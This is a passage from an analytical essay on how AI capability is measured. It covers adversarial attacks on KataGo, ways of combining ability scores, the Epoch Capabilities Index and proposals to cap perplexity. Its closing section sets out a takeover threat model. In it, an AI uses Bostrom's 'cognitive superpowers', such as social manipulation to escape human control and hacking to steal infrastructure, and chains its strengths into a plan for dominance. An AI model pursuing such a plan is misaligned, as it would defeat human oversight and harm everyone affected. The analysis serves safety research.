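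Another problem with the comparison to Carlsen is that he learns. A person who lost to a strange plan would be wary of it in the next game, but the frozen KataGo lost to the same plan in 973 of 1,000 games. Nobody can freeze a person and train an attacker against the copy, so the worst case for humans is unknown. Tseng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking whether an opponent can lead the system into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. The versions of KataGo they tested do not meet that standard.

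So KataGo is superhuman in the typical case, but the versions that researchers attacked were not superhuman in the worst case. Those versions would also not count as "superhuman overall" in the open-contest sense, which allows any opponent.

### From Go to general-purpose systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easier domains in which to build a system without such weaknesses. KataGo is far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the ring attack gave the defenders a specific problem to fix. If a large average advantage didn't protect KataGo under these conditions, it isn't safe to assume that one would protect a general-purpose system.

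The case can't show how common such weaknesses are outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Playing only against itself may have left KataGo with gaps that a language model, trained on text by many people, doesn't have. Language models also fail on inputs designed to trick them, as Tseng and colleagues note, but these failures may have a different cause.

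The attackers could also practice as much as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, an advantage they wouldn't always have. Anyone can do this with a model that is free to download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit suspicious use and change the model after an attack, but an attack developed on another system may still work. Pelrine, for example, used the ring method to beat Leela Zero as well as KataGo.

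A tester could apply the same method to a general-purpose model in any contest with a clear result, such as negotiating the price of a used car. The tester would freeze the model and train a second one to get the best deals it can from the first, then have experienced human negotiators face the same opponent. If the opponent gets very good deals from the model but poor ones from the people, the model has a weak point, even if it normally negotiates better than any of those people. If the opponent fails to get good deals from the model, the tester should report how much training the opponent had, then train another from a different starting point.

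## Combining the scores: averages, weakest links and thresholds

After measuring a system's abilities and searching for its weak points, a tester may still want a single overall verdict. This requires a rule for combining the scores, and the verdict can depend on which rule the tester chooses. Suppose one system scores 70 on each of two abilities and another scores 100 and 50. The second has the higher average (75 against 70), but the first has the higher floor, or lowest score (70 against 50). The two rules differ in compensability, the degree to which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Averaging allows a lot of compensation, while judging a system by its floor allows none.

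### The AGI Score

A prominent composite score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The score covers ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

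| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Sample questions test whether the system can recall the name of someone it met yesterday or the plot of a film it watched last weekend. GPT-4 also scored zero, so the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came entirely from other abilities.

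GPT-5 is now an old model. It scored 150 in August 2025 on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. No official AGI Score seems to have been published since GPT-5's. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still uses the 2025 scores. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different graders may reach different totals. GPT-5's scores are still useful for comparing combination rules, but they are poor evidence about current systems.

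Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage and so have a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. An equal-weight average doesn't fit that comparison, because a point gained in any ability raises the total by the same amount. Changing the weights helps only a little. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would still score 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

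### Means that depend more on the weakest scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the type of average instead. The generalized mean of *n* scores between 0 and 1 is

*M*(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all scores *s*. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

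If a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1. These are power means with exponents of 1, 0, −1 and −∞, and the lower the exponent, the less the strong ability makes up for the weak one.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, and calculating the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 0.000001. Fourati also uses an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which added up to 58%.

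| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The summary score is the average of *M*(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1. Fourati considers it more realistic than the arithmetic mean, partly because GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a demanding test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because that score depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the puzzles.

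### How much depends on one small constant

The published scores total 57%. Their geometric mean is about 15% when 0.000001 replaces the zero, but this result depends heavily on the replacement value. The last column below shows the result if GPT-5's memory storage really improved to 30%, a case Fourati also simulates.

| GPT-5 | Zero replaced by 0.000001 | Zero replaced by 0.01 | Memory storage at 30% |
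|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.001% | 9% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0.0001% | 1% | 30% |

Replacing the zero with 0.01 instead of 0.000001 raises the geometric mean by 24 points, even though GPT-5 itself is unchanged. A real improvement from 1% to 30% would add only another 15 points. Most of the rise in Fourati's simulated case therefore comes from the choice of constant. Fourati takes the rise as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability can greatly improve a system's overall balance, which may still be true.

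The geometric mean also depends on the units of the scores. Fourati's formula defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but the published 16% follows only if the scores are fractions. On the 0 to 100 scale, the same constant would give a geometric mean of about 10%.

Fourati interprets the constant as the smallest competence that a test can detect. By that standard, a constant of one in a million is far too small for most tests. A system that fails 100 out of 100 independent questions could plausibly have a success rate of up to 3%, and with a memory score of 3%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 43%.

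The summary score has the same weakness. For the published profile, it rises from about 23% to 36% when 0.01 replaces the zero. The score also depends on the range of exponents. With the original constant, *M*(*p*) averages about 45% between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 but only about 1% between *p* = −1 and *p* = 0, so including the negative exponents roughly halves the score.

A threshold rule avoids the constant by requiring a minimum score on every ability. GPT-5 passes on five of the ten abilities at a threshold of 50% and on eight at 40%, because three of its scores are exactly 40%. The number of passes can jump when the threshold moves slightly, but the rule shows clearly which abilities fall short.

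### Whether every ability on the list is needed

The value of a weakest-link rule depends on which abilities it lists. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that an equal-weight total treats a complete lack of memory like a complete lack of speed. A slow system may still be generally intelligent, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be.

The geometric mean doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that a deaf adult scores zero on auditory processing, another person scores zero on memory storage, and both get full marks on the other nine abilities. Both have an arithmetic mean of 90% and, with Fourati's constant, a geometric mean of 25%. Every other generalized mean with equal weights also gives them the same score. Yet nobody would conclude that the deaf adult lacks general intelligence, while the other person might be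 unable to hold a job or live alone.

Adding an irrelevant ability can distort an overall score as much as omitting an important one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind. If they had included smell and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, its arithmetic mean would have fallen from 57% to 52% and its geometric mean from 15% to 5%.

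Dividing abilities into smaller parts has a similar effect. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning but zero on one part of it, "adaptation", which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and is worth one point out of 100 in the AGI Score. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts of reasoning, that zero cuts the score from 70% to 19%. Auditory processing drops from 60% to near zero because GPT-5 scored zero on parts such as rhythm and musical judgment, despite full marks for recognizing speech.

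Fourati concludes that the original scores are inflated and that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. These collapses are better evidence that the rule fails on long lists, because almost everyone would score zero on something in a detailed enough list. Many well-educated adults, for example, can't keep a beat.

A weakness also matters less if the system can work around it. A model can keep a long record of a conversation to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or search the web because it can't recall facts reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. A long record may be enough for a task that takes an hour, but they argue that it stops being practical when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

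The tester can handle both cases by setting thresholds for the abilities a particular use requires and averaging the rest. For a system that must manage a project for six months, memory would need a threshold and musical judgment could be left out.

### A scale that stops at human level

A full AGI Score represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher in that subject. A scale capped at human level can show only whether a system falls short of people, not whether it is superhuman. Clipping z-scores also discards differences above the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's definition, and the AGI Score doesn't measure it.

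On a capped scale, every generalized mean reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. The choice of mean therefore affects how close GPT-5 appears to be to AGI, but not what AGI would require. On a scale without a cap, the choice can determine whether a system counts as superhuman.

Suppose a system checks proofs 16 times as fast as the fastest person, writes reports as fast as the fastest writer, and operates a computer half as fast as the fastest user, with equal quality in each case. Its relative speeds are 16, 1 and 0.5, and anything above 1 is superhuman.

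| Rule | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean | 2.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.5 |

Here the right rule can depend on how the tasks fit together. Suppose a job consists of the three tasks done one after another, and each takes the fastest people an hour, so they finish in three hours. The system needs about 4 minutes for the proofs, 60 for the reports and 120 for the computer work, or just over three hours in total. It is slightly slower than the fastest people, which matches the harmonic mean.

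If the three tasks are separate, each gets an hour, and all units of output are equally valuable, the arithmetic mean is correct and the system is far ahead. If three copies of the system work side by side on a production line and every product needs all three tasks, the slowest stage limits output, and the line produces half as much as one staffed by the fastest people.

### Rankings without a common scale

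Relative speeds can be averaged because each compares the system with people in the same way. Often a tester has only several rankings, with no common scale. An obvious way to combine them is by majority, so that system A beats system B if it ranks higher on most measures. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can fail, using results from a logic test for three older models:

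| | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so the majority comparisons form a cycle and no model is best. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. They searched many combinations of measures, so this shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most comparisons contain one.

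Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model to the comparison can reverse the order of two others. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore lowered Claude's rank on time without affecting GPT-3.5's, which put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

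The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind are unavoidable in general. Arrow's theorem concerns voters, but Morreau (2014), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, discusses how it carries over to criteria of overall merit. Applied to AI systems, it covers any rule that turns several rankings of three or more systems into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

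- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each measure ranks those two.
- No single measure always decides the result.

The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may follow a pattern that rules out cycles. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has one best model and the others get steadily worse moving away from it in either direction. With an odd number of measures, majority comparisons then always give a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%.

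Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, also by Morreau, explains that grades can work if every measure uses them the same way. A tester could grade each ability as "below average", "average", "expert" or "above every human", then compare systems by their median grade. This meets Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, when the number of measures is odd. If the standards for awarding a grade can differ greatly between measures, the impossibility result applies again. Numerical scores also need to be comparable across abilities to avoid it.

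A method of combining scores can escape Arrow's theorem and still leave open whether strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's median score on the ten abilities is 50%, and it would still be 50% if its memory storage score rose from zero to 40%.

Scores are also hard to combine when they come from different kinds of measurement. One reaction time can be twice as long as another, but a judge's ranking of essays gives only their order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to show that no sensible rule can combine such measurements. Under the theorem's conditions, one group of measurements alone must determine the overall result.

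Hedden and Nebel reject one of those conditions, that the overall ranking must stay the same when the numbers on a scale change in certain ways. The requirement is reasonable if only the units have changed, as when a tester switches from seconds to milliseconds. It is much less reasonable if the numbers are a thousand times larger because every system has become a thousand times slower. Once the tester fixes the units, many combination rules become possible again. Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a particular rule, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept. On their argument, "superhuman overall" can be meaningful, but the choice of rule still depends on the purpose of the claim.

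Measuring every ability against the same people provides a common unit. With z-scores, a tester can say that a system's lead is larger in memory than in mathematics. Points on the AGI Score instead measure how much of a task list a system can do, so equal scores for vision and working memory may not be equally rare among people.

Even a proper human scale doesn't show how much each ability matters, and it can't guarantee that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study in which language models' scores on human psychological questionnaires did not predict their rankings on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

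A tester should therefore publish the full profile, name the lowest-scoring ability, and report the result under more than one combination rule. For GPT-5, this would mean the ten separate scores, the lowest score of 0% in long-term memory storage, an arithmetic mean of 57%, and a geometric mean of between 15% and 43%, depending on how the tester treats the zero. To support a claim that a system is superhuman, the scores must also come from a scale that extends beyond the best human. If the system outscores humans under every rule, the verdict doesn't depend on whether strengths can offset weaknesses. If it does so only under the arithmetic mean, whoever makes the claim should explain why the system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses in the intended use.

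## Whether one general-capability index can stand for the whole profile

A composite such as the AGI Score depends on its designers' choice of abilities and weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates one number for each model from whatever benchmarks people have run. This works only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as a coding test and a math test.

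The similarity of those two figures is the best argument for a single number. If a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in math nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test, a long profile might add little information beyond that number.

### How the index is built

Any one benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their formula predicts a model's score from its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

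score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, with difficulties of 2 and 4. Model X took only the easier one and scored 73%, which corresponds to a capability of 3. Model Y took only the harder one and scored 50%, which corresponds to a capability of 4. Y ranks higher despite its lower score because its benchmark was harder. The formula predicts that Y would score 88% on the easier benchmark and X would score 27% on the harder one. The difficulties are estimated from the scores of other models that took both benchmarks.

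A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate indexes for software and math.

The numbers on the scale are set by convention. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so Epoch has to fix two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, GPT-5's capability was 2.65. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean "15% better" than 130. Both fixed points are AI models, and no point on the scale marks human level.

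The index is simple but predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It accounts for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, and does better than most of them. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic uses its own version of the index in a similar way. One of its model cards, quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, puts Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above a trend of 13.6 points a year.

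The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, points out that the distances depend on the shape of the formula. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. The essay also warns that the speed-up in 2024 might partly reflect changes in the benchmarks, because their makers design them to distinguish between the models available at the time.

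### One dimension or several

Researchers can use principal component analysis to check how much a single number leaves out. With two tests, each model can be plotted as a dot, with its math score on one axis and its coding score on the other. If the dots fall along a diagonal line, a model's position on that line gives both scores, so one number is enough. If they form a round cloud, it takes two. Principal component analysis does the same with dozens of tests. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

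For two tests with equal spread and a positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation. This is 84% when *r* is 0.68 but still 50% when the tests are unrelated, so these percentages are hard to compare between studies with different numbers of tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, far more than it would in random data of the same size, and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability should. Only one other component was distinguishable from noise, and only barely. Models scored high on it if they were good at office and computer tasks but comparatively weak at vision and the hardest math. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch named this component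 "Claudiness".

Even this small second component matters to someone choosing a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. The distinction matters for untested abilities,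 because a high index would be a reason to expect them to be strong in the deep case, but they could still be weak in the contingent case.

Earlier studies used a related method, factor analysis, and reached different answers. David Ilić reported a single general factor in 2023. The same year, Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) cites a later paper by Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

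A one-factor account and a three-factor account can both be right. Psychologists often describe human abilities as a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it. If the three factors are correlated across AI models, a general factor will summarize them, and the three will still describe the variation it leaves out.

Krakauer's own results suggest that the general factor may have weakened. On four older benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. This is consistent with models becoming more specialized, but four models are far too few to establish it. With only four, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the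 scores were random.

### Why agreement between models doesn't locate people

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks agree. Here is an invented example:

| | Math | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| Model B, 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| Model C, 2026 | 80 | 90 |
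| Model D, 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between math and writing is 0.95. But in each year, the model that is better at math is worse at writing, so the correlation within a year is −1. The 0.95 is therefore no help to someone choosing between C and D. Epoch warns of this effect in its own data, where the models with results on METR's time-horizon test date from 2019 to late 2025.

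Including only recent models would remove this problem but not a more basic one, which is that correlations between models contain no information about people. Suppose four models and the best human on each test get these scores:

| | Science exam | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 35 |
| Best human | 70 | 95 |

The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, so a single component accounts for all the variation. Yet every model scores far below people on the puzzles, and the human scores don't fit anywhere on the models' scale. People's exam score would put them halfway between Models 2 and 3, where the expected puzzle score is 25, but their puzzle score would put them at a level where a model would score 210 out of 100 on the exam.

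The index has the same problem, because its formula gives each benchmark one difficulty value, *D*, for every test-taker. The visual puzzles are hard for models and easy for people, so no single value of *D* is right for both.

A task can also be so hard for models that they all score zero, even if people find it easy. Like a task that every model passes, it then contributes nothing to the correlations and does not help rank the models. A weakness that all models share could therefore be missing from the index.

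### Adding people to the index

In 2026, researchers tried to put people on the Epoch scale. They collected scores for nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts in a field, and treated each group as one more test-taker. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. To fit people and models on one scale, the researchers dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, the kind most likely to reveal a model's weak points.

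They then restored those benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions, and the researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The results describe the best models at the end of August 2026:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
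| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities (long, practical tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than the one-ability version did. It also leads to a different conclusion about whether AI is superhuman. The best models were above every human group only on the science axis. On the other axes, either they were not or it was unclear whether they were.

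Even the science result is narrower than its name suggests, because the tests reward knowing an entire field, whereas a working chemist knows part of it well and looks up the rest. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly below chance, while experts answering in their own field scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. On a chemistry test, the experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

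The human positions are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only about 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every ability and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, the human groups' positions were different in four of ten runs, and in those four the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence. The forecasts therefore vary too, but in most runs the trend reaches expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027.

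That part may already be out of date, because the data predate GPT-6 Astra and the leading models now come close to full marks on the original ARC-AGI. If puzzles stop separating models from people, the axis built on them will no longer show where people are ahead, and the researchers will need new tests that people find easy.

The four-ability model still has the problem that strengths can offset weaknesses within each benchmark. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. The data are therefore too limited to show whether performance on real tasks depends more on the average of the required abilities or on the weakest one.

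### Perplexity as a limit on superintelligence

The choice of a single number could soon affect policy. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

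Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is pretraining. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It predicts as well as if it had narrowed each choice to four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

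The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques used to build AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one kind of prediction. OpenAI measures how well its models do this on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematics.

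Perplexity has two advantages over a collection of benchmarks. It doesn't require anyone to choose a list of abilities or weights, and models don't reach full marks on it after a year or two. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But a loss of 0.76 doesn't correspond to any level of human ability, and nobody knew in advance that models would produce major mathematical results at that level. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki acknowledges the measure is detached from practical tests of what a model can do. A limit on perplexity can hold AI at a chosen perplexity, but it can't by itself control how AI's abilities compare with people's. The proposal partly avoids this problem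 by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which developers could test directly.

Better prediction doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.82. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its perplexity is 1.11.

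Perplexity also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

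This is central to Anthropic's reply of December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures behind the first, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability scores for four OpenAI models:

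| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss and the score rank these models in opposite orders, so they can't both stand for general capability.

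Kaplan also objects that developers could respond by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Developers could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

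Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan wants developers to track three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. With this short profile instead of a single number, developers could spot a model that had become good at evading monitoring even if its loss and overall capability had hardly changed.

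## Which weak points limit strategic advantage

A short profile like Kaplan's is useful only if it covers the abilities that could change who holds power. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. A system can gain one without beating people at everything, but it needs the abilities that some workable plan requires and has to use them against opponents who are trying to stop it.

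### Decisive strategic advantage and cognitive superpowers

How much capability a system would need to dominate the world depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may also require safety from future attacks.

A team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, according to an estimate quoted in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team could steal what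 it didn't produce. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force.

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarizes them:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
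| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A system that hacks better than any individual but worse than the world's security experts together doesn't have the hacking superpower.

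An AI might use one strength to gain others. An AI that excels at AI research could build the social skills it lacks. One that excels at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it, as a comment on *Superintelligence 8* suggests. One that excels at hacking or business could get the money to hire researchers. Bostrom makes a similar argument about forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at from the start, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually lead to the others.

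If a system can use its strengths to fix its weaknesses, a capability profile taken today may be a poor guide to what it could do after a year of preparation. But each step of such a plan can fail. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of stealing enough money, an 80% chance of hiring good researchers with it, and a 70% chance that they fix its weak ability. The whole plan then works about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50).

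### The weakest-link argument

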